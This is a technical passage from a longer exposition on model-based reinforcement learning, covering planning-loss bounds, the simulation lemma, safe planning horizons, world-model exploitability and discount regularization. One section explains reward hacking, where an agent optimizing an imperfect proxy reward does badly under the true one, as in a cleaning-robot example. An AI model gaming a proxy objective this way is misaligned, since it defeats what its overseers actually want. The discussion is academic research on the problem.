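The policy count enters only in the last step of the proof, where it is needed because the planner uses the data to choose π̂. For a policy fixed before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality would apply to that policy alone. Because of the optimizer's curse, the proof instead has to bound the error of every policy the planner might have selected.

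Step 1 is very loose. The truncation term compares the value of one policy under two discounts, but the actual loss from a lower discount is the difference in value between two policies under the same discount. If the same policy is optimal in M for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, planning with the lower discount causes no loss in an exact model, yet the truncation term is 90% of the largest possible loss. Lefebvre and Durand call the bound loose because it ignores the structure of the task, and they derive one that accounts for it.

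### How large the bound is

The formula is far from predicting actual losses, as an example shows. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, with R_max = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, and we allow for all 1,024 policies at every discount. The agent has tried every action in every state 100,000 times.

| Planning discount γ | Effective horizon | Truncation term | Estimation term | Bound on the loss |
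|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0 | 0.02 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90.0 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80.0 | 6.6 | 86.6 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 91.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 165.0 | 165.0 |

The bound has the expected U shape, with its lowest point near γ = 0.97. No policy can be worth more than 100 in this problem, so no planner can lose more than that. Even at its lowest point, with two million transitions in total, the bound guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than 85% of this maximum. At γ = 0.99 it guarantees nothing. The theorem explains why the loss should fall and then rise again as γ increases, but it gives almost no information about the size of the loss.

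With a fixed policy count, the formula is simple enough to show how the best discount depends on the data. Writing H for the planner's effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the bound in this example is

100 − H + c·H², with c = 2·√( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n) )

which is lowest at H = 1/(2c). That horizon is 30 steps for 100,000 samples, and it grows with the square root of n. An agent needs four times as much data to justify looking twice as far ahead, until H reaches the task's own horizon.

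The same formula raises a question about the explanation, because it implies that a lower discount factor protects against overfitting almost entirely by shortening the horizon, which gives errors less time to accumulate, and very little by shrinking the set of policies. The policy count appears only inside a logarithm and a square root, so going from 1 policy to 1,024 increases the estimation term by 43%, whereas going from γ = 0 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 10,000. The count matters more in larger problems, but even with 10,000 states it can change the estimation term by a factor of only about 23. Arumugam and colleagues also found that the shape of the bound hardly depends on their estimate of the policy count.

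Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for random MDPs of this size and found the U shape only for a narrow range of dataset sizes. They estimate that the bound is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at γ = γ_eval with more than 900,000. The formula roughly agrees with the upper figure but not with the lower one. At 10,000 samples per action and state, it gives about 95 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0, and the bound is lowest at γ = 0 only with about a hundred samples or fewer. Jiang and colleagues' experiments fall in that range, with 2.5 to 25 samples per action and state on average. Minimizing the bound for those datasets would always select γ = 0, which was not the best discount on average.

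Theorem 2's bound is loose partly because of how it is proved. If the planner uses γ_eval, the bound requires 27 million samples of every action in every state to guarantee a loss of at most 10 in the example, and this number grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. The best possible worst-case requirement grows only as 1/(1 − γ)³, which gives 10,000 samples in the example before constants and logarithms. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) proves that certainty equivalence matches this rate with any efficient planning algorithm. A long-horizon planner therefore overfits less than Theorem 2 would suggest.

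### When the rewards are unknown too

Theorem 2 depends on the rewards being known, because otherwise the set Π(R, γ) would itself change with the data. In Theorem 3, Jiang and colleagues drop this assumption by replacing the policy count with Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a class of functions can fit pure noise. Each policy π defines a function r + γ·V(s′; π, M, γ), which takes a sampled reward r and next state s′ and returns the total value they lead to. To measure the complexity, one takes the n samples for some action and state, labels each with +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and finds the policy whose function matches these meaningless labels best. The average quality of that match over many rounds of coin flips is the complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ

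planning loss ≤ truncation term + [2/(1 − γ)] · [ 2·C + (3R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( ln(4|S||A| / δ) / (2n) ) ]

where C is the highest complexity for any action and state.

This version includes all |A|^|S| policies at every discount factor. A lower γ reduces the complexity by making the values smaller and more alike, without excluding any policy. This is consistent with Theorem 2, where most of the reduction in the bound came from the shorter horizon.

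Jiang and colleagues measured C on 10,000 random MDPs and found that it rose with γ throughout and was lower with more samples, but they did not prove that it always rises with γ. The new bound is also not necessarily tighter than the one in Theorem 2. With the numbers in the example above and γ = 0.97, the part under the square root alone contributes 40, compared with 18 for the whole estimation term in Theorem 2. An agent also could not calculate C from its data, because the formula uses the values of the true environment.

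### Experiments on random problems

The bounds are too loose to show that a lower discount factor helps, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each action in each state, they chose five possible next states at random, gave each a random weight between 0 and 1, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. They also drew average rewards at random between 0 and 1 and added some noise to the rewards the agent observed.

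For every MDP, Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories. Each trajectory started in a random state and consisted of ten random actions. From each dataset they estimated both the transition probabilities and the rewards, computed the optimal policy in the resulting model for eleven planning discounts (0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and 0.99), and calculated how much value each policy lost in the true MDP. Collecting data this way is more realistic than the theorems assume, because some actions get more samples than others. They repeated the experiment with equal numbers of samples and got similar results.

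For a typical MDP from this collection, the planning loss had the predicted U shape as a function of γ, with a minimum well below γ = 0.99. Larger datasets reduced the loss and moved the minimum to a higher γ. The discount factor with the lowest loss, averaged over all MDPs and datasets, rose with the number of trajectories but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps in a task with a horizon of 100. In almost all of the 1,000 MDPs, the best discount factor was higher for larger datasets.

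The averages of 0.4 to 0.65 are weak evidence of how short the horizon should be, although their rise with more data is informative. Several discounts often produce the same policy and therefore the same loss, and Jiang and colleagues broke such ties at random. Choosing among the eleven discounts purely at random would give an average of 0.50. Even with a perfect model, the average would stay below 0.99, because every discount that yields the optimal policy would tie for the lowest loss.

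A comparison of fixed discounts avoids this problem. While testing cross-validation as a way to choose γ, Jiang and colleagues also averaged the losses for γ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 over 10,000 random MDPs. Planning with γ = 0.99 did relatively badly with few trajectories, and low discounts did relatively badly with many. None of the three was best at every dataset size. The same paper reports a similar pattern for tree search depth.

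The benefit of a lower discount factor is easy to reproduce on random MDPs, but it can be small. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the same kind of random MDP and dataset sizes, but without noise in the rewards. Intermediate discounts again did best, and the best discount again rose with the amount of data. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) used these MDPs as a case where a lower discount was already known to help. It assumed known rewards and drew a new MDP for every dataset. When every state-action pair had the same number of samples, the average loss stayed between roughly 2.2 and 2.4 over the whole range of planning discounts, so choosing the best discount instead of the worst reduced the loss by no more than about a tenth.

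### What random problems cannot show

Looking ahead has limited value in a random MDP. Every action earns some reward and can lead to five of the ten states, so after a few steps the agent could be almost anywhere, regardless of what it did first. A planner that considers only the next two or three steps therefore misses little. But if the only reward were 20 steps away, a planner with γ = 0.5 would multiply it by about one millionth, and even a tiny error in the estimated immediate rewards would outweigh it. The experiments show that the loss can be lowest at a short horizon, but not how often this happens in tasks where distant rewards matter.

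The counting argument also fits these MDPs unusually well because their rewards differ between actions. In many tasks the reward depends only on the state, as when an agent earns a point for being at a goal. All actions then tie at γ = 0, and the first claim of Theorem 1 does not apply. The construction behind the third claim then works for every γ above 0, because departing from the policy brings no immediate gain to offset the worse future. Every policy can therefore be optimal at every γ, and lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 excludes none of them. If a lower discount factor still helps in such tasks, it must do so for another reason, such as the smaller range of values in Theorem 3.

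A lower discount factor can help with such rewards, as Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) found in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, using a task called Two Goals. The agent moves along a line with an average reward of 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other, and the task ends when it reaches either. The training data was 15 trajectories of ten steps. When the actions in the data were random, a lower discount factor did better than two other forms of regularization. As more of the actions came from the optimal policy, this advantage disappeared, and eventually none of the three methods improved on ordinary planning. The amount of data never changed, so dataset size alone does not determine whether the planner should shorten its horizon.

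Jiang and colleagues always used random starting states and random actions, which spreads the data fairly evenly over the MDP. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied agents that learn values directly from data, without a model. They found that a lower discount helps more when the data cover the states evenly, and when the agent's position depends for a long time on where it started. Random MDPs have the first property but not the second, so it is hard to say whether they exaggerate or understate the benefit. Even coverage is the less realistic condition, since an agent that has already learned something about its task will visit some states far more often than others. With only modestly uneven data from the same ten-state MDPs, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues got better policies by mixing the estimated transition probabilities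 with uniform ones than by lowering the discount.

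## How long a horizon a given model error allows

Jiang and colleagues' bounds depend on how many transitions the agent has sampled, so they do not cover approximation error, which more data cannot remove. Another approach is to start from the size of the model's error, whatever its cause, and work out how far ahead an agent can plan before the error matters.

### From one step to many

Researchers often measure the error of a one-step prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model estimates them as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, so the model has put 10% of the probability on the wrong state. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Below,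 δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions.

Models estimated from few samples have a large δ. If an action has five equally likely outcomes and the agent tries it ten times, the estimate is off by 0.24 on average, and the worst of twenty such estimates is typically off by 0.4. The average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 6,400 samples of each action in each state.

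Now imagine an agent that follows the same policy in the environment and in the model. After one step, the two distributions over states overlap by at least 1 − δ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that each further step preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap. After t steps, therefore,

distance between the state distributions ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ

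With δ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.63 after 100 and 0.95 after 300. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simpler bound min{1, tδ}, which is nearly the same when tδ is small.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns one-step errors into errors in value. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how often an exploring agent must visit a state before it can trust its estimates there. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately, so the accuracy it requires depends on the number of states. Later versions use the distance between whole distributions. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and h is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), then for every policy

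| value in the environment − value in the model | ≤ δ·h(h − 1)

To prove the bound, let D be the largest error in the policy's value at any state. In one step, the model puts at most δ of the probability on the wrong states. Since values differ by at most h, this adds at most γδh to the error. The model's value for the next state may also be off by up to D, which adds at most γD. So D ≤ γδh + γD, which gives D ≤ γδh² = δh(h − 1). The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon increases both the number of steps where the model can be wrong and the error each of those steps can add.

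When γ is close to 1, this bound can exceed the largest value that any policy could have. The recursion adds a new error of δ at every step, even after the two state distributions have stopped overlapping and there is no correctly placed probability left to misplace. Lobel and Parr avoid this by working with the overlap directly. The expected reward at step t can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, and adding up these differences with weights γᵗ gives

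| value in the environment − value in the model | ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This is the older bound divided by 1 + (h − 1)δ, so the two agree when the error is small relative to the horizon. For δ = 0.01 they compare as follows:

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

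No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In the environment, an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a probability δ at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. This error acts like extra discounting, since the agent's value in the model equals its value in the environment with a discount factor of γ(1 − δ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that improvements have to come from how the model is trained, not from better analysis.

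As in Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 2, the planning loss is at most twice the error in value, so Lobel and Parr limit it to twice their bound. For a planner with a discount below γ_eval, one can add the truncation term from the same theorem:

planning loss ≤ (h_eval − h) + 2·[ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ) ]

where h_eval is the task's effective horizon. With γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is lowest at a horizon of about 42 steps. The argument for a shorter horizon therefore doesn't require the errors to be sampling noise. As a guarantee, though, this is nearly as weak as the policy-counting bound: the loss is at most 82 out of a possible 100.

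### When the model reverses a ranking

A model can get every value wrong and still be safe to plan with if it ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitability solely by whether the model reverses the ranking of any two policies.

The paper's main theorem covers policies that may choose their actions at random. It excludes trivial models and environments, in which all policies have the same value, and equivalent models, which rank all policies exactly as the environment does. In every other case, the model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy reachable by slightly changing its action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, so limiting the planner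 to good policies is not enough to rule out reversals.

At any policy, the proof compares the gradient of the value in the environment with the gradient of the value in the model, both taken with respect to the action probabilities. If the gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. Making that change and making the opposite change give two policies, one with the higher value in the environment and the other with the higher value in the model. Even if the gradients are only 1 degree apart, 1 in 180 directions raises one value and lowers the other.

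Avoiding a reversal requires the gradients to point the same way throughout the open subset. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behavior of such a function in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. The gradients must therefore point the same way for all policies, and the paper shows that the model must then be equivalent.

The theorem places no lower limit on the size of a reversal. The two policies may differ in value by a billionth, in which case the choice between them would not matter in practice.

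### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition of exploitability adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes an imperfect proxy for the true reward function and performs poorly under the true one. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

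One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, the reverse of the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen but doesn't reverse any of the owner's rankings.

Skalse and colleagues proved the same theorem about open subsets for reward functions, but their proof does not work for models. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for all states and actions, each multiplied by the policy's expected discounted number of visits. The value is linear in the rewards because the visits do not depend on them, but it is nonlinear in the transition probabilities, which affect the visits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses the argument about ratios of polynomials to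 cover both cases.

The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. This case matters because certainty-equivalence planning in a finite MDP can always choose a deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many of those. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward function. They prove this by gradually turning the true reward function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so at the first tie the proxy ranks some policies as equal that the true reward function does not, but it has not yet reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

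Models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that pays 1 and one that pays 0. The three available policies choose correctly in both states, in only the first state, or in neither. Under any transition probabilities, the first policy earns the maximum, the last earns nothing, and the other earns something in between. Every model therefore ranks them correctly, so no model can be unexploitable without also being equivalent. The mathematical parallel is incomplete here, but this hardly matters for planning, since no model of this task could make the planner choose a worse policy.

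An accurate enough model can also preserve the ranking of any finite set of policies that have no ties, because it cannot reverse the order of two policies whose values differ by more than twice the value error. But this may require extreme accuracy. With 1,024 deterministic policies and values between 0 and 100, at least two policies must have values within 0.1 of each other. For γ = 0.99, the tight bound guarantees their order only if δ is below about 0.000005. Few users would find that much accuracy worth obtaining to avoid a loss of at most 0.1.

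### The safe horizon

The paper therefore also defines a version of exploitability that ignores small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable if some policy π beats π′ by more than ε in the environment while π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. For this to happen, the model's errors in valuing the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is at most ε, this is impossible. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon

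H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For rewards between 0 and 1, no model with error δ is ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most H, whatever set of policies the planner considers. When ε = 1, H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the allowed horizon about tenfold. If the errors come from sampling, that reduction takes 10,000 times as much data.

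The paper also gives a simpler rule, under which a model is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is below √(ε/δ). For ε = 1, the limit is 10 steps when δ = 0.01 and 100 steps when δ = 0.0001, almost the same as under the exact formula. The rule also limits reversals to about 100δ for γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ for γ = 0.99.

The square root appears because ε stays fixed while values grow with the horizon. A tolerance of 1 is 9% of the largest possible value at 11 steps but only 1% at 101, so the longer horizon has to meet a stricter standard. If the tolerance is instead a fixed 10% of the largest possible value, the same bound allows a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is roughly proportional to the model's accuracy:

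| Model error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 37 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 106 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 322 | 1,112 |

Actual reversals can be much smaller than the formula allows. The paper compares two exploitable models of a three-state task with γ = 0.9, where no value can exceed 10. One has an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The other is more accurate, with an error of 0.64, but its largest reversal is 4.35. A smaller δ therefore does not guarantee smaller reversals, because the effect of an error depends on where it occurs.

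### Limits of the guarantee

A reversed pair of policies does no harm if the planner would never choose either of them. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, which they call "arguably too strict". A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes the pair of reward functions hackable, even though an optimizer is unlikely to find that policy. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that future work could base a more graded measure on *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than some reference policy. The corresponding test for a planner would be whether its plan does worse than a reference such as the policy that collected the data.

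An exact planner that uses the model with the task's own discount returns a suboptimal policy only if that policy's value in the model is at least as high as the optimal policy's. Every loss from such planning therefore involves a reversal or a tie between these two policies, but most reversals cause no loss.

Staying within the safe horizon also doesn't keep the loss below ε. Suppose ε = 1 and two policies are worth 10 and 8.2 in the environment but 9.1 and 9.2 in the model. The planner chooses the worse policy and loses 1.8. This doesn't count as a reversal of more than 1, because the worse policy's value is only 0.1 higher in the model. Lobel and Parr's argument about planning loss gives a weaker guarantee here, of 2ε.

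A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses a single discount for planning and evaluation. In the example that proves the safe horizon tight, an agent starts in a state with a reward of 1 per step and can go left or right. In the environment, going left is safe, while going right leads with probability 0.01 to a state with no reward and no exit. The model swaps the two actions. At the safe horizon of 11 steps, the policies are worth 11 and 10, so the reversal is within the tolerance of 1. But the planner goes right at every discount above 0, so if the task's own discount is 0.99, the agent's return is about 50 instead of 100, however short its planning horizon. The safe horizon therefore identifies the tasks a model is good enough for. It doesn't establish that lowering the planning discount will help in a task with a longer horizon, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*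 presents the safe horizon as confirming Jiang and colleagues' result.

The guarantee also depends on the model's worst prediction. By default, Jiang and colleagues' model gives an untried action an equal chance of leading to each state. If the action actually always leads to the same state, this prediction has an error of 0.9 in a ten-state MDP. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then about two steps, even if the rest of the model is perfect and the agent would never take that action.

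An exact form of the simulation lemma, which Jamieson, in *lecture 2b*, of a course at the University of Washington, presents, is more informative. In words, it is

value error = γ × sum over states and actions of [ discounted visits in the model × error in the expected value of the next state ]

A wrong prediction adds no error to a policy's estimated value if the policy never reaches it in the model, or if the model confuses states that are equally valuable. This explains how the less accurate of the two three-state models could have the smaller reversals. It helps a planner only a little, because planners tend to favor policies that visit overvalued states.

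Kearns and Singh dealt with unvisited states by changing the model. Their planner keeps only the states that the agent has visited often enough, and redirects all other transitions to a single state with zero reward and no exit. The simulation lemma then applies to every policy in the reduced model, since the remaining estimates are accurate. The agent also computes a second plan for reaching the excluded states. They prove that if the first plan is not nearly optimal, an agent following the second has a good chance of reaching an excluded state and collecting data there.

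### Models that predict a single next state

Total variation distance is of little use for many neural world models. A model that predicts one exact position for a robot arm will almost always be slightly off, and two distributions that each put all their probability on a different point have a total variation distance of 1. The formula then gives a safe horizon of 1 + ε, however small the error. An alternative is to measure the distance between the predicted state and the true one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that the model's Lipschitz constant L is central to how this error grows over many steps. L is the largest factor by which the model can increase the distance between two states in one step.

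If each prediction adds an error of at most e, the total error after k steps is at most

e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose e = 0.01. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. With L = 1, it grows steadily to at most 0.5 after 50 steps, while with L = 1.1 it can reach 11.6. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses this result to argue that training a model on one-step predictions improves planning only indirectly. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) derive the effect on total reward. With L = 1 and no discounting, the state errors over H steps contribute an amount proportional to H(H − 1)/2, which again grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

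These bounds are worst cases too, and can be far too pessimistic. Song and Cai tested models of systems of 50 connected parts, arranged in seven different ways. They estimated that the models could amplify an error in one step by an average factor of between 9 and 225, depending on the arrangement, which is enough to make the bound grow very large within a few steps. But the median error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32 in any arrangement, and at step 32 it was lowest in the one with the factor of 225. Some rollouts did diverge, most often in the arrangement with a few highly connected hubs, whose factor was only 24.

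## What lowering the discount does to the model, and other restraints with the same effect

The bounds so far treat a lower discount factor as a way to give the model's errors less time to build up. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, proved that lowering the discount also has the same effect on the chosen policy as keeping the task's discount and planning in a model altered so that every action in every state has the same extra chance of sending the agent to a random state. This equivalence makes a lower discount easier to compare with other regularizers. It also shows a weakness of lowering the discount when the agent has tried some actions far more often than others.

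### A distorted model with the same optimal policy

Let v be any probability distribution over states. The distorted model mixes v into every estimated distribution of next states:

T_mix(s, a, s′) = (1 − ε)·T̂(s, a, s′) + ε·v(s′), with ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval

Here ε is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not a tolerance as in earlier sections. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V(s′) be the highest such value in state s′. In the distorted model, under the task's own discount,

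Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ_eval·(1 − ε)·Σ T̂(s, a, s′)·V(s′) + γ_eval·ε·Σ v(s′)·V(s′)

where the sums run over all next states s′. The last term contains neither s nor a, so it is a single number c, which acts like an extra reward at every step. Such a reward raises all values by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), and changes no choice. Without it, the equation is the one for the original model with a discount of γ_eval(1 − ε), which equals γ.

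Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 gives ε = 0.09, or 1 in 11. The planner then chooses as if every step had a 1 in 11 chance of moving the agent to a random state, whatever it had just done. The agent would keep an advantageous position for 11 steps on average. The choice of v affects the values but not the policy, so the planner would choose the same actions if these moves always led to the best state, or always to the worst. The result also shows that any policy a short-horizon planner might return is optimal under a higher discount in some other model, and this proof is shorter than the one that used the slowed-down environment.

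Lowering the discount is also equivalent to one kind of worst-case planning. Suppose an adversary can redirect a fraction R of the probability at every step to any state. It will always pick the state with the lowest value, whatever the agent's current state and action, so the extra term is again a constant. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the best policy against this adversary is the ordinary optimal policy for a discount of γ(1 − R), where γ is the original discount, and takes this as a sign that such adversaries have "limited applicability". *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same lower discount for tasks with a zero-value fail state, but tests the policy with the original discount, as Jiang and colleagues do. R is the same for every transition, including those the agent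 has observed many times.

### The best-known transitions get the strongest prior

A Bayesian planner would regularize its model mainly where it has little data. A common way to do this is with a Dirichlet prior, which adds pseudo-observations to the real counts. With ten states, for example, a uniform prior worth 10 pseudo-observations adds one imaginary visit to each possible next state. If the agent has tried an action N times and the prior is worth A pseudo-observations, the estimate is a weighted average of the observed frequencies and the prior's distribution, with weight A/(N + A) on the prior. This weight shrinks as N grows.

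A lower discount gives the mixed-in distribution the same weight ε for every action in every state. To reproduce that with a prior, its size would have to grow in proportion to the data:

A = N·(γ_eval − γ)/γ

Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 implies a prior with a tenth of the weight of the real observations. The table compares this prior with one fixed at 10 pseudo-observations.

| Times the agent tried the action | Prior implied by γ = 0.9 | Its weight | Weight of a fixed prior worth 10 |
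|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% |

After 1,000 tries, an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.016. Mixing in a uniform distribution over ten states lowers the estimate to 0.46, which introduces an error more than twice as large. After 10 tries, the standard error is 0.16, and the same mixing barely reduces it. If the agent has tried all actions equally often, the designer can compensate by raising γ as the data grow. If it has tried some actions more often than others, no single γ suits both the well-known and the poorly known actions.

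The other drawback is that v is the same for every state and action. Actions usually have different effects, and someone who knows the task can often describe them roughly in advance, but a discount factor can't incorporate that knowledge.

### Tests with uneven data

Rathnam and colleagues first sampled every action in every state equally often. On ten-state random MDPs, the lower discount and the uniform prior then produced identical losses, as the theorem requires. For the other tests, they drew each transition's state and action at random, so the counts differed by chance, and compared a lower discount with a uniform prior of fixed size.

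As on the random MDPs, the fixed prior did better on River Swim, a task with six states in a row. Swimming left always succeeds and leads to a small reward, while swimming right, against the current, often fails but leads to a large one. The choice of method and its strength mattered far more here, with average losses ranging from roughly 6 to 30. Rathnam and colleagues later added a four-by-four grid with randomly placed rewards, where the two methods performed about equally. On River Swim they also tried a prior that assumes one action always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right. This prior did better than both general methods, although its assumption is not quite true of the real task.

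The largest test used a simulator of low-grade gliomas (a type of brain tumor) that other researchers had fitted to patient data. Each month the agent decides whether to give a chemotherapy drug. The state consists of three tumor measurements and the drug concentration, each divided into four ranges, for a total of 256 states. The reward is the month's reduction in tumor size, minus a penalty for treating. In the training data, the simulated patient received the drug at random with a fixed probability.

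The lower discount and the fixed prior performed similarly across many settings of the simulator. Both could do much worse when their strength was badly chosen, and losses ranged from about 240 to 300. These results are evidence that the strength of regularization matters. They don't support the claim that a lower discount copes worse with uneven data, for which the evidence comes from tasks with ten or fewer states.

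### A separate strength for each action

Rathnam and colleagues' remedy is to give each state-action pair its own mixing weight. They chose the weight that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities after mixing with a uniform distribution:

ε∗(s, a) = K/(K + N), with K = Σ T(1 − T) / Σ (1/|S| − T)²

where T is short for T(s, a, s′) and both sums run over the next states. K has the role of the prior size A, so the best prior has a fixed size that depends on the action and not on the amount of data. An action with five equally likely outcomes among ten states has K = 8, which gives the prior a weight of 44% after 10 tries and 0.8% after 1,000. An action that always leads to the same state has K = 0 and needs no prior, because a single try reveals its outcome.

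The formula requires the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't have. Using the observed frequencies in their place would fail where the prior matters most. After one try the action looks deterministic, so K would be 0 and the agent would plan as if the observed outcome were certain. In their tests, Rathnam and colleagues instead sampled many sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data, and chose the weight with the lowest average error over these samples.

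On the small tasks, this method did better than a lower discount and at least about as well as a fixed prior. On the tumor simulator, it came close to the lowest loss that either general method reached at any strength. It needed no tuning, which is useful because a small dataset leaves little data to set aside for comparing strengths. Using the true probabilities in the formula reduced the losses on the small tasks further. A version for continuous states beat every fixed discount on a one-dimensional River Swim, but an analogous method for learning without a model did poorly.

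Using different weights for different states or actions does not correspond to using different discount factors for them, because the derivation above works only if the mixed-in term is the same number for every state and action. Different weights make that term vary.

Methods for learning from a fixed dataset often restrain the agent most where data are scarce. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common ways to do this: keeping the policy close to actions that the data support, and lowering the estimated values of other actions. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) adapts the strength of such restraints to the state. Mixing with a uniform distribution is less cautious because it moves the estimated value of a poorly known action toward an average, which can raise the estimate as well as lower it.

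### Restricting the set of policies

The planner can also keep the model and the discount unchanged and consider fewer policies. Arumugam and colleagues' theorem on planner overfitting shows that the loss is then at most the value given up by the restriction plus twice the model's largest error in valuing any permitted policy. The factor of two arises because the model may both undervalue the best permitted policy and overvalue the one the planner chooses. The theorem holds whatever the source of the model's errors and however the designer chose the permitted policies.

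A smaller set of policies limits the damage but doesn't generally prevent the model from ranking some of them in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which finite policy sets and tasks allow a model's ranking to differ from the environment's without reversing the order of any two policies.

Arumugam and colleagues tested the effect of limiting the policy network's size on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent fires a spacecraft's thrusters to land it gently on a target. They trained a neural network to predict the next state from 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each. They then trained policies entirely inside this model, using networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units, and averaged the results over 40 runs. Larger policy networks kept earning more reward in the model, but performance in the real task got worse beyond about 250 units.

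There were eight million transitions, so a shortage of data is probably not the main cause of the model's errors. The model had only two hidden layers of 32 units and may have been too small to represent the landing accurately. If so, restricting the policy can also limit the harm from errors that more data would not remove. However, the experiment covers a single task, and Arumugam and colleagues did not compare smaller networks with a lower discount.

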